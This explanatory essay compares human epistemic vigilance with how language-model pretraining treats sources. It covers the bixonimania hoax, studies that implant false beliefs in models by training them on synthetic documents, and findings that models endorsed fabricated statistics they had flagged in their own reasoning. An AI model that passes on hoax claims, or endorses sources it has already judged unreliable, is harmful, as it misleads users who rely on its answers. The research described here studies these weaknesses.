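# Epistemic vigilance toward sources in humans and in next-token prediction

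## What is epistemic vigilance, and why might next-token prediction lack it?

Epistemic vigilance is a term from cognitive science for the mental mechanisms by which people guard against misinformation from others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that because people depend heavily on what others tell them, and others are sometimes mistaken or dishonest, people weigh both the speaker and the message in deciding what to believe. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also get most of their information from other people, but they get it by being trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Because a model has to predict all of that text, whether it was written by careful experts or by cranks and liars, one might suspect that it has no vigilance at all.

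Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and blamed it on computer screens. In 2024, they put out two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

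Suppose a person with itchy eyes comes across one of these papers. She can understand its claim without believing it, because the university does not exist, the author's name is a joke, and the methods section includes an admission that the paper is made up. Now suppose the same page is in a language model's training data. At each point in the page, the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next words more probable. The procedure treats the text about blue light, the made-up disease, and the admission of the hoax in the same way, without checking who the author is.

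By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania to users as a rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. These answers are weaker evidence of missing vigilance than they appear. Some scientists cited the papers too, so the sensible reader described above is somewhat idealized. It is also unclear whether the chatbots picked up the claim in training or from a web search. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that developers use as training data, but also mentions that AI systems now take in information from the live internet. The team had begun spreading the claim only early that year, so a chatbot may well have found it through a web search. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations, the name came up only after the chatbot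 had gone through conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. That ordering might reflect some discount for a poor source, or just the small number of pages that mentioned the word. Telling these apart would require comparison with a matching claim from a good source.

### What a hearer has to judge

The papers on bixonimania are testimony, which is something that one person tells others, in speech or in writing, and that they can base beliefs on. A reliable source of testimony needs competence, which means being in a position to know, and honesty, which means intending to tell the truth. (Sperber and colleagues often write "benevolence" for the willingness to share genuine information with one's audience.) According to Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and epistemic vigilance*, incompetent speakers often misinform by accident because they believe what they say, while malevolent speakers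 do it on purpose. The bixonimania case involved both kinds of misinformation. Its inventors knew that the disease was fictional, whereas a scientist who cited the preprint in good faith had not checked it.

Neither property is fixed for a given person. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is generally a good guide to Japanese prints but a worse one when she is selling a print herself. Judging sources this precisely takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness instead.

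Sperber and colleagues treat dishonesty as a more serious risk than incompetence. Other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, so even blind reliance on their competence would probably benefit us. But while the hearer wants true and relevant information, the speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better. If hearers had no defence against this, they could easily stop benefiting from listening, so Sperber and colleagues claim that vigilance must have evolved together with communication. This argument gives a reason to expect vigilance in people and identifies its purpose, which is to protect hearers from the harm of acting on false beliefs. It doesn't show how people exercise that vigilance.

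Vigilance is different from suspicion. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, and they can do so safely because everyone watches everyone else a little, mostly without noticing. On this view, the opposite of vigilance is blind trust, and a vigilant hearer may believe nearly everything she hears.

Epistemic vigilance presupposes that a hearer can comprehend a message, by working out what the speaker means, without accepting it as true. Suppose Andy thinks that Joan is a badly paid junior academic, and objects when Barbara asks Joan to bring champagne to a party. Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because only that would answer his objection. If he had looked for a reading he already agreed with, he would have taken her to mean that Joan has some money,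 as most people do. He interprets the remark as if he were going to accept it, but may then decide that Barbara is wrong.

The two processes may be less separate than this suggests. Mazzarella argues that vigilance also shapes comprehension, using a case in which Carol, bored at a party, tells her husband John that it is late. She wants him to think the babysitter must leave, but she has secretly arranged for the sitter to stay on, and John knows about the arrangement. If he assumes Carol is honest, he will suppose she means something else, such as the last train. He can work out what she meant only if he suspects her. But even on Mazzarella's account, John can understand Carol without believing her, and pretraining appears to lack this gap between comprehension and acceptance.

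### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then scores this prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next.

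Suppose that the model has reached the word "blue" in a sentence about bixonimania and the next token is "light". If the model gave "light" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that point is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gave "light" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the loss for a text of $T$ tokens as

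$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average, known as the cross-entropy loss. The training procedure changes the parameters little by little to bring it down.

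The formula for the standard loss has no term for the author, so tokens from unreliable authors count as much as any others. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. The right answer is "light" because that word came next on the page. A hearer who believes in bixonimania may waste money on special glasses, but a model in pretraining is penalized only for failing to predict what the hoaxers wrote.

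Human vigilance and pretraining differ most when a new claim conflicts with an old belief. In Mazzarella's summary of the human case, a hearer who trusts the source and holds the old belief loosely will revise the belief, while a hearer who distrusts the source will reject the claim. If the source is authoritative and the old belief is firm, the hearer checks how the claim fits with the belief. Pretraining always adjusts the parameters to make the next token in the text more probable. The adjustment tends to be larger when the model had given that token a lower probability, so, other things being equal, a surprising falsehood produces a larger correction than a familiar truth. But each update corrects a prediction about one text in one context, and how far the correction spreads to the model's answers elsewhere is an empirical question.

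There are two qualifications. First, developers choose which documents to include and in what proportions, and some have also changed the loss. *Rho-1* (2024) describes previous pretraining as applying the loss uniformly to all tokens, and proposes scoring tokens with a second model and training only on the more useful ones. The score measures how well a token fits the kind of text the developers want, which may not match how reliable its author is. Such choices can keep the model from training on a hoax, but then the developers are exercising vigilance rather than the model.

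The other qualification is that earlier text can provide information about the author. Yuan and colleagues point out that every token enters training twice, once as a target for the model to predict and again as context for predicting later tokens. The joke name at the top of the bixonimania paper is part of the context for everything below it, and a model that recognizes the joke can better predict the thanks to the Starship Enterprise. So although the loss doesn't depend directly on who wrote the text, information about the author can help lower it. However, the model has to get this information from the text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the only context at the start of a document is a marker that the document has begun. At that point, the model has no information about the source unless a developer has added it.

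After pretraining, developers post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant. They reinforce helpful, accurate replies and discourage inaccurate or harmful ones.

### What "believing" means for a model

A person who accepts a claim believes it, but it is doubtful whether the word "believes" applies to a model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call it potentially "fraught" to attribute beliefs to a language model, though they think it sensible to attribute them to the characters whose words a model produces, including the assistant that users talk to. For questions about vigilance, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses the claim consistently in its answers and reasoning. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs as people do.

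Using a claim consistently is a stricter standard for belief than repeating it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models believed false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model could recite that claim from memory alone, so they tested whether it would use the figure in code for a smart oven, whether it would maintain the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) resembled those for true statements. The results did not always agree. One model, after training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Belief in the modest sense therefore comes in degrees, and a chatbot's answer to a single question is poor evidence of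 it.

### Three questions inside the contrast

The apparent contrast is now easy to state. People can understand a claim and decline to accept it because of its source, while pretraining pushes a model to predict every claim regardless of its source. But "the model lacks vigilance" could mean at least three different things:

- **Representing.** Does the model represent reliability? A researcher could look for a difference in its activations between a hoax paper and a sound one, or simply ask the model which of them to trust.
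- **Learning less.** Does the model learn less from unreliable text? A researcher could train one copy of a model on the hoax and another copy on the same claim in the style of a reputable medical reference, then ask both about blue light with neither text in view.
- **Discounting.** Does the model discount unreliable text when reading? Here training is over and the parameters stay fixed. The researcher puts the page into the model's prompt, as a web search might, and sees how far the source affects the answer.

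A person who judges a website to be dubious usually discounts its claim on the spot and so does not come to believe it. A model's treatment of a claim in its prompt can differ from what it learns from the same claim in training, since reading and training happen at different times and by different means. Slocum and colleagues found that models would often use a false claim from a persuasive prompt but abandon it under pressure, whereas a claim implanted by training on synthetic documents often survived the same pressure. Testing how a model treats a page in its prompt is therefore no substitute for testing what it has learned from training on that page.

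A model that represents a source as unreliable will not necessarily discount its claims either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation, yet treated the same kind of statistics as valid when they had several sources to combine. Sometimes a model flagged the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. The defect was in the source's evidence rather than its identity, but the gap between detecting a problem and acting on it is the same. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Learn2Discern, a benchmark of news outlets, with a similar distinction between misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement. The remedies would differ, because only a model that misjudges its sources needs better information about them.

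Learning less is the hardest of the three to picture, because "learning" is ambiguous. A model might learn to predict the bixonimania papers extremely well, down to the joke acknowledgements, and still answer that no such disease exists. It would have learned a great deal about the text without accepting its claims. The kind of learning that matters for vigilance is internalization, the degree to which a trained model answers related questions as if a statement in its training data were true. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that ordinary training could itself make internalization depend on the source.

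None of these tests requires a model to work as a human mind does. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which studies how models use cues such as a source's identity and track record, takes the distinction between source and content from research on people but explicitly does not assume that models share people's psychological mechanisms. That seems the right way to borrow the term. The equal weighting of tokens counts most directly against the idea that models learn less from bad sources, because the loss has no built-in discount for them. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that models represent reliability, because recognizing a hoax can help a model predict the rest of it. The formula leaves almost entirely open whether a finished model discounts what a bad source says, since its use of a page depends on the patterns it learned in pretraining and on how post-training changed them.

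## How do adults judge whether a speaker is competent and honest?

According to Sperber and colleagues, adults have several mechanisms for vigilance. People can assess the speaker by considering what she knows about the topic and what she stands to gain if they believe her. They can also assess the message by checking it against their own beliefs and judging the arguments for it. People often have to rely on reputation when they have never met the speaker.

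### Why hearers have to calibrate their trust

Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it, a point that Mercier (2010), in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, takes from biologists who study animal signals. Senders who gain nothing stop signalling and receivers who gain nothing stop paying attention, yet any individual sender would gain even more by manipulating the receivers. Signals can stay honest if they are hard to produce, because an animal that sends one shows that it is able to. Human speech takes almost no effort, but hearers can still penalize a speaker who misleads them by trusting her less afterwards. Vervet and rhesus monkeys do something similar when they stop acting on the alarm calls of an individual that has given a series of false ones, although Sperber and colleagues suspect that the monkeys simply treat those calls as noise.

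Hearers need to trust others enough to learn from them, but not so much that they are easy to exploit. Sperber and colleagues infer from how much humans communicate that people calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both speakers and audiences on average, which is compatible with many individual mistakes about whom to trust.

Deception is harder to guard against than error because a liar is trying to get past the hearer's defences. She can choose claims that are difficult to check, and will usually present herself as well-meaning and well-informed. In the research that Sperber and colleagues review, people are poor at detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. Hearers therefore need other evidence of dishonesty, such as what the speaker has to gain.

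Sperber and colleagues object to the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. They argue that a hearer who was not already vigilant could not recognize those circumstances. They suggest that hearing someone speak may start two processes at once, one that works out why the message would matter if it were trustworthy and one that assesses whether it is. The second process may find no reason for doubt, so people can be vigilant and still trust a great deal. In a review of Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust, which is the reverse of what one would expect if trust and vigilance were opposites.

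### Judging competence

People often rely on general impressions, which form very quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Willis and Todorov, who showed participants photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and asked them to rate each person. The quick and unhurried ratings had a correlation of 0.73 for trustworthiness and 0.52 for competence. This suggests that people largely judge a stranger's trustworthiness at a glance, and competence less so. The correlations don't measure whether the ratings were accurate, and it is hard to see how a face could show whether someone knows a particular subject.

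Past accuracy is better evidence, but a single mistake may be bad luck, so a sensible hearer would react more strongly when the evidence against a source is stronger. Blakey, Melis and colleagues report in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* that adults make this kind of distinction.

### Judging honesty

An experiment on honesty ideally holds competence fixed and changes only the speaker's motives. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, came close to this with a two-player online task. Both players answered the same questions, and after a first attempt Player 2 saw either Player 1's advice or Player 1's own answer, which the experimenters called "spying". Both numbers drew on the same person's knowledge, but Player 1 gave only the advice for Player 2 to read.

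Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later gave a version of the task to language models, and they describe the original in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Players briefly saw a mix of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the number of each. Under cooperative payoffs, both players earned a reward if at least one of them was right, whereas under competitive payoffs only the player with more correct answers did. Competition made Player 1's advice less honest, and Player 2 was least influenced by Player 1 in that condition. Player 2 preferred to spy when given the choice.

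Motive had a modest effect on belief, though. On average, people moved 34% of the way from their first guess toward a piece of advice and 37% of the way toward a spied answer. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, when Player 2 could choose which kind of information to see, advice had more influence than spying, whatever the payoffs.

The effects are much larger when the speaker's motives are spelled out. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which 626 American adults imagined getting recommendations about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better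 choice for them than other cards. Their ratings fell as the bonus grew, but fell less when they thought the adviser cared about them.

Each participant rated all sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus, so the differences between them were easy to notice. The experiment is good evidence about how people reason once they know a speaker's interests, but outside the laboratory, hearers often have to find out for themselves that the speaker earns a commission.

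### Why competence and honesty are separate judgements

Research on children suggests that adults judge a speaker's knowledge and intentions separately. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate in the past. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that they also prefer benevolent informants, and that they consider what others have told them about an informant's moral character. A report that someone is unkind doesn't indicate how much she knows, so children who act on it are using a different kind of evidence than past accuracy. By age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

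The two judgements also require different kinds of thinking. To discount an ignorant speaker, a child only needs to understand that the speaker doesn't know, but to detect a liar she has to understand that the speaker believes one thing and wants her to believe another. Vigilance toward dishonesty and toward incompetence both improve markedly at around four, so the two don't develop on clearly separate schedules. The case for separating them rests much more on the evidence children use than on the age at which they begin to use it.

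### How far should a claim move a listener?

Probability theory makes the question precise. By Bayes' rule, a hearer should start with the odds she gave the claim beforehand and multiply them by a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{speaker makes the claim} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{speaker makes the claim} \mid \text{claim is false})}.$$

A speaker who has no idea which credit card is better is equally likely to recommend a given card whether or not it is the better one. The likelihood ratio of the recommendation is therefore 1, and the hearer shouldn't change her mind. The same is true of an expert who will recommend whichever card pays him a commission. If an expert wanted the hearer to choose badly, the ratio would be below 1, and she should lean against the card he recommends. Knowledge makes an honest speaker more useful, but it also makes a hostile speaker more dangerous, at least until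 the hearer realizes that he is hostile.

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, calculate these probabilities from the speaker's motives. They assume that the speaker values an action $a$ by the hearer as a mixture of what it is worth to each of them:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a).$$

Here $R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's reward, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker imagines a naive listener who believes whatever he says, and tends to say what would lead that listener to the action the speaker values most. The vigilant listener knows this, so she considers what he would have said if the recommended option were good for her and what he would have said if it were bad, and then applies Bayes' rule.

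A stripped-down case with two credit cards shows how this works. Suppose the better card is worth 1 to the hearer and the worse one 0, and she initially thinks that each is equally likely to be better. The speaker knows which is which and expects her to follow his advice. He recommends the DoubleCash card with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is how much more he values her taking DoubleCash than the other card, and $\beta$, which is 5 in this example, determines how consistently he acts on that preference.

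Take a stranger with $\lambda = 0.2$ who gets a bonus worth 1 to him if she takes DoubleCash. If DoubleCash is the better card, $d = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1$, and he recommends it with probability 0.993. If it is the worse card, $d = -0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$, and he still recommends it with probability 0.953. The hearer learns almost nothing from his advice, and her confidence in the card should rise only from 50% to 51%. The same calculation for a close friend with $\lambda = 0.8$, and for speakers with no bonus, gives these levels of confidence after the recommendation:

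| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 73% | 51% |
| Close friend ($\lambda = 0.8$) | 98% | 95% |

The bonus removes nearly all the value of the stranger's advice but barely affects the value of the friend's. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Oktar and colleagues compare it to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on, which accounts for the water and makes rain less likely. Similarly, the bonus accounts for the stranger's enthusiasm, so the quality of the card is no longer needed to explain it.

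In the examples so far, the speaker has known which card is better. If the friend has no bonus but can pick out the better card only 70% of the time, the hearer's confidence should rise to 69%. That is less than for the well-informed stranger with nothing to gain, because the friend's goodwill doesn't make up for knowing less.

In a first test with 77 adults, Oktar and colleagues found the pattern in the table. Larger bonuses reduced trust, but less so for advisers whom participants saw as altruistic. Participants also rated the card below neutral when the stranger recommended it, as if his advice could count against it. In the model, however, even a completely selfish speaker is merely uninformative when his interests are independent of the listener's.

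People might get similar results without this reasoning. They could take the adviser's benevolence, subtract the size of the incentive, and trust accordingly. In the experiment with 626 adults, this rule of thumb accounted for 31.9% of the variation in ratings and the Bayesian model for 31.7%, so overall they fit about equally well. The experimenters therefore ran a second study, with 555 adults, in which adviser and hearer gained together. In the credit card version, for example, they split the bonus equally. The rule of thumb still predicts that a bigger bonus lowers trust, while the Bayesian model predicts that it raises the hearer's opinion of the card. Ratings went up, and in all three scenarios the Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with average ratings, while the rule of thumb's correlated negatively.

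This shows that people don't automatically trust someone less for being paid. It is weaker evidence that participants trusted the adviser more. Half of a $1,000 bonus makes a card a better deal no matter who recommends it, and in the medical version the payments depended on the doctor's past success with patients, which is a sign of competence. The experimenters explained the shared rewards to participants beforehand and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them. They also leave open the possibility that people switch between rules of thumb to suit the situation.

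The Bayesian approach also covers speakers who mislead without saying anything false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Checking the statement would reveal no error, so the hearer has to ask how likely the investigator would be to choose these words if the drug had worked well.

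### Checking the message against existing beliefs

In the card example, the hearer began with no opinion. Usually she has one, and it can count against a claim no matter who makes it. A few claims, such as "I am mute" said aloud, can be judged without comparing them with other beliefs. A hearer can't check the rest against everything she knows. Sperber and colleagues propose that she instead checks a remark against the few relevant beliefs that come to mind as she understands it. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy mentions that he is 22. You will probably notice the conflict because you know how long medical training takes. Then you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.

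People treat what they are told differently from what they perceive. If you think Joan is in the garden and then hear her voice in the living room, you update your belief at once. If someone tells you that she has moved, Mercier argues that it is more cautious to favor your old belief, and that the conflict between your belief and the speaker's claim is also a reason to trust the speaker less in future. As a result, people who are wrong may come to distrust those who try to correct them.

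There is good evidence that people favour their own opinions, including the players above who moved only about a third of the way toward their partner's answer. It is less clear whether vigilance is the reason. People may instead stick to their views because they can easily think of reasons for them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, put participants under time pressure, which should have weakened such an effect, and found that they were no less conservative. They suggest that conservatism is adaptive because the interests of speakers and hearers rarely coincide exactly. But they also found signs that people give more weight to an opinion when it is repeated, which is hard to explain as vigilance because repetition doesn't make an opinion more likely to be true.

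A mechanism that rejected every claim that clashed with the hearer's beliefs would be of little use, because the most valuable information is often what the hearer didn't already believe. Mercier therefore uses the term "open vigilance". *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless they trust the speaker or are given a good argument.

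### Evaluating arguments

An argument can persuade a listener who doesn't think the speaker is competent or honest. Mercier's example is Paul, a casual football fan, who hears that Brazil won the World Cup in 1964. Nothing that comes to mind conflicts with this, so he accepts it. Valérie knows that Brazil won in 1962, but Paul may not take her word about football. So she reminds him that France won in 1998 and that World Cups are four years apart, both of which he already believes. By counting back from 1998, Paul can see for himself that there was no World Cup in 1964.

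Mercier and Sperber believe that reasoning evolved so that speakers could persuade vigilant hearers and hearers could tell good arguments from bad. They use the theory to explain confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks. This bias hinders someone thinking alone but is useful to someone making a case, provided that people who disagree are there to examine it. When the members of a group already agree, nobody examines the case, and their views tend to become more extreme.

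In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that in dozens and perhaps hundreds of experiments, people given a good argument changed their minds in the expected direction, though "maybe not enough". Doubts about a speaker can also help people judge the evidence itself. In a 2020 experiment by Gierth and Bromme, which Oktar and colleagues cite, some participants learned that a scientist had links to lobbying, which led them to interpret the scientist's misleading evidence more accurately, though the experiment's title qualifies this with "for some people".

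### Using reputation

People constantly rely on speakers whose past accuracy they have never been able to observe. Often they know only the reputation of the speaker or her profession. In an international Ipsos poll cited by Oktar and colleagues, 50% of people said they trusted teachers and 12% said they trusted politicians, though most respondents have presumably dealt with very few politicians in person.

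In a small group, gossip may keep reputations fairly accurate, because many members know the person first-hand and can compare their impressions. Sperber and colleagues are much more pessimistic about reputations that spread through large populations. If ten people say that a doctor is brilliant, their agreement is much stronger evidence if each has been her patient than if they all heard it from the same friend. People can notice in face-to-face conversation that opinions share a source, but they usually can't on a larger scale, so many reputations keep spreading only because people are already repeating them.

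Institutions can do some of the checking that individuals can't. Medical licences and doctorates certify that more qualified experts have tested someone's competence, and peer review subjects a scientific claim to criticism before most readers see it. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* applies the same idea to newspapers, which it treats as social systems whose function is to supply testimony good enough to base beliefs on. A reader who trusts a newspaper without knowing the reporter relies on other people's vigilance and only has to judge the newspaper.

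### What the mechanisms need

A hearer can't estimate the competence or interests of a speaker she can't identify, which is why a rumour with no traceable origin is hard to assess. She can still check its content and weigh any arguments for it.

A listener also needs to remember who said what, so that if a speaker misled her last year, she can take that into account today. Mermelstein, Barlev and German (2021) tested the hypothesis that selective remembering is one of the functions of vigilance, which makes sense if people rely on memory to decide later whom to trust.

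Vigilance takes effort, and people may not bother when nothing depends on the answer. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a radio comment about a sport you don't follow. If forced to guess, you might say it was true, but you would have had no reason to examine it. Pantazi and colleagues found that high personal stakes may make people less vulnerable to false information, although by default participants tended to believe even claims explicitly labelled false. Stakes also affect what it means to accept a claim. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier contrasts an employee who is too frightened to speak after seeing her boss shred documents with people who publicly claim that the CIA organized the September 11 attacks. The second group say they believe in a murderous conspiracy but don't act as if it might come after them.

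Finally, hearers need to find out later whether a speaker was right. Once the hearer learns whether the friend's credit card has hidden fees, she can adjust her opinion of the friend's advice. Harkness suggests that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes discovering that they were wrong. That would explain why Yamagishi's most trusting participants were such good judges, since people who rarely take advice have few chances to learn whose advice was worth taking. It could equally be that good judges trust more because they are deceived less often.

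## How well does human vigilance work?

People could have all of these mechanisms and still be easy to fool. Some experiments seem to show that people believe whatever they understand, at least for a moment, and others seem to show that people can barely tell lies from truths. Both sets of results have partly held up, but neither shows that people accept testimony blindly.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

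Descartes thought that a person can hold an idea in mind without judging it and decide later whether it is true. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare the two views to two libraries. In Descartes's library, novels get a red tag and nonfiction gets a blue one, so an unread book has no tag. In Spinoza's library, only novels get a tag, so an unread novel looks just like nonfiction. Both systems identify every book correctly once the librarian has finished, so one can only tell them apart by interrupting the librarian before then.

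In the first experiment, 35 students read supposed translations from Hopi, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most statements, they saw the word "true" or "false", and on some trials a tone then sounded and they had to press a button as fast as possible. When tested later, students correctly identified true statements 55% of the time without the tone and 58% with it, but for false statements accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. This is what Spinoza's library predicts, though distracted students still called false statements false (35%) about as often as they called them true (33%).

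The second experiment was closer to the case of a source people already distrust. Students watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each video, whether the man was really happy. Distraction again reduced accuracy only for the false smiles, from 65% to 35%, and a warning beforehand didn't help. But the analysis included only 18 students, and each saw just one distracted false smile with a warning beforehand, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

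A 1993 follow-up by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone suggested that the effect could matter in practice. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some sentences as false. According to *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008), readers who were short of time or busy with a second task later mistook false sentences for true ones, and the false sentences swayed the prison terms they recommended.

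### When falsity is worth remembering

Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had a reason to care whether a Hopi translation was false. Learning that "A Monishna is a star" is false tells you nothing about what a Monishna is, whereas learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false tells you quite a lot about Patrick. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran experiments much like Gilbert's with statements that were informative when false and, by Sperber and colleagues' account, did not find automatic acceptance. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* offers the explanation that people who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false remember that Amy is conservative, instead of storing the sentence with a "false" tag that they might lose.

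Prior knowledge also protects people. Richter and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 36 students and real statements. Some were about things the students were unsure of ("Tooth paste contains sulfur") and others about things they knew well ("Soft soap is edible"). Distraction reduced accuracy on false statements from 55% to 45% for the unfamiliar kind and from 83% to 79% for the familiar kind. The second drop was not statistically significant, although with so few students a small effect can't be ruled out. In a later experiment, participants only had to judge whether words were spelled correctly, yet they found it harder to answer "yes" when the word made a sentence false, apparently because they had checked the sentence against what they knew without being asked.

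In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) found that participants mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but more often mistook true statements for false ones when they were implausible. This is evidence against the view that understanding a statement always brings belief with it, since the error should then run in the same direction for any statement.

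### Belief or a good guess?

There is also a simpler explanation for Gilbert's results. A student may remember reading that a Monishna is a star, forget whether it was true, and guess "true" because most of what people say is true. Suppose that she remembers the label with probability $d$, and that when she has forgotten it she guesses "true" with probability $g$. If those are the only two answers, her chances of being right are

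$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{marked true}) = d + (1-d)\,g,$$
$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{marked false}) = d + (1-d)(1-g).$$

With $d = 0.6$ and $g = 0.7$, she is right about 88% of true statements and 72% of false ones, even though she remembers both kinds of label equally well. Suppose distraction lowers $d$ to 0.4 and raises $g$ to 0.8 by making her a little readier to guess "true". She is still right about 88% of true statements, but only 52% of false ones. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern of Gilbert's result, including the 20-point drop, without assuming any automatic belief.

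Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Their participants tended to call statements they had never seen false rather than true. They also answered no more slowly about items on which they had been distracted, although being unsure might have slowed them. The first finding doesn't settle the matter, because a person can recognize a statement and forget only its label. The second is better evidence, but people may also guess quickly.

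Later experiments tested the guessing explanation directly. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, showed 82 students silent clips of people telling the truth or lying, followed by the correct answer, sometimes with a distracting tone. When students later had to choose between "truth" and "lie", distraction raised the share of "truth" answers from 47% to 56%. When they could also say they were unsure, "truth" made up 48% of their truth-or-lie answers without distraction and 51% with it, not a significant difference.

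Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), described in the Psychonomic Society article, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. With obscure trivia, distraction weakened memory for "true" and "false" labels alike. With translations such as "A monishna is a star", the raw answers resembled Gilbert's. According to the model, this was because people guessed "true" more often and remembered the "true" labels less well, which neither Spinoza's account nor Descartes's predicts. They suggest that people tag whatever seems useful to tag.

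Spinoza's view still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people generally believe what they hear even when they know it is false, and that what they already know does not at first affect what they believe. A more recent defence, *Belief*, points to evidence that people draw further inferences from information they took in while distracted, which it takes to show more than guessing on a memory test. Street and Kingstone reply that a hidden belief is hard to test if it cannot be detected whenever people are allowed to answer "unsure".

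Fact-checks provide a more practical test. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports that corrections of unfamiliar claims reduced belief in those claims when readers could concentrate and had no effect when readers were distracted. If people accept a false claim on reading it and need effort to reject it, the distracted readers should have come away believing the claims more.

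These experiments make automatic belief unlikely as a general rule. They don't rule out a weaker claim that matters just as much for vigilance, which is that people who are busy or uninterested often fail to keep track of the fact that something is false. In nearly all of these studies, the experimenter told participants what was false, so the results show whether people can use that information but not whether they can identify falsehoods by judging a speaker.

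### Losing the label and keeping the claim

That weakness shows up even without distraction. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, had 248 people read a short description of an everyday event, such as a dinner with friends, in which the font colour marked 30 sentences as true and 10 as false. Tested immediately afterwards, they classified only 51% of the sentences correctly. When they were wrong, they were much more likely to mistake a false sentence for a true one than the reverse (odds ratio 3.68). But three quarters of the sentences were true, so "true" was also the best guess for anyone who had forgotten the colour, and the study didn't separate guessing from memory.

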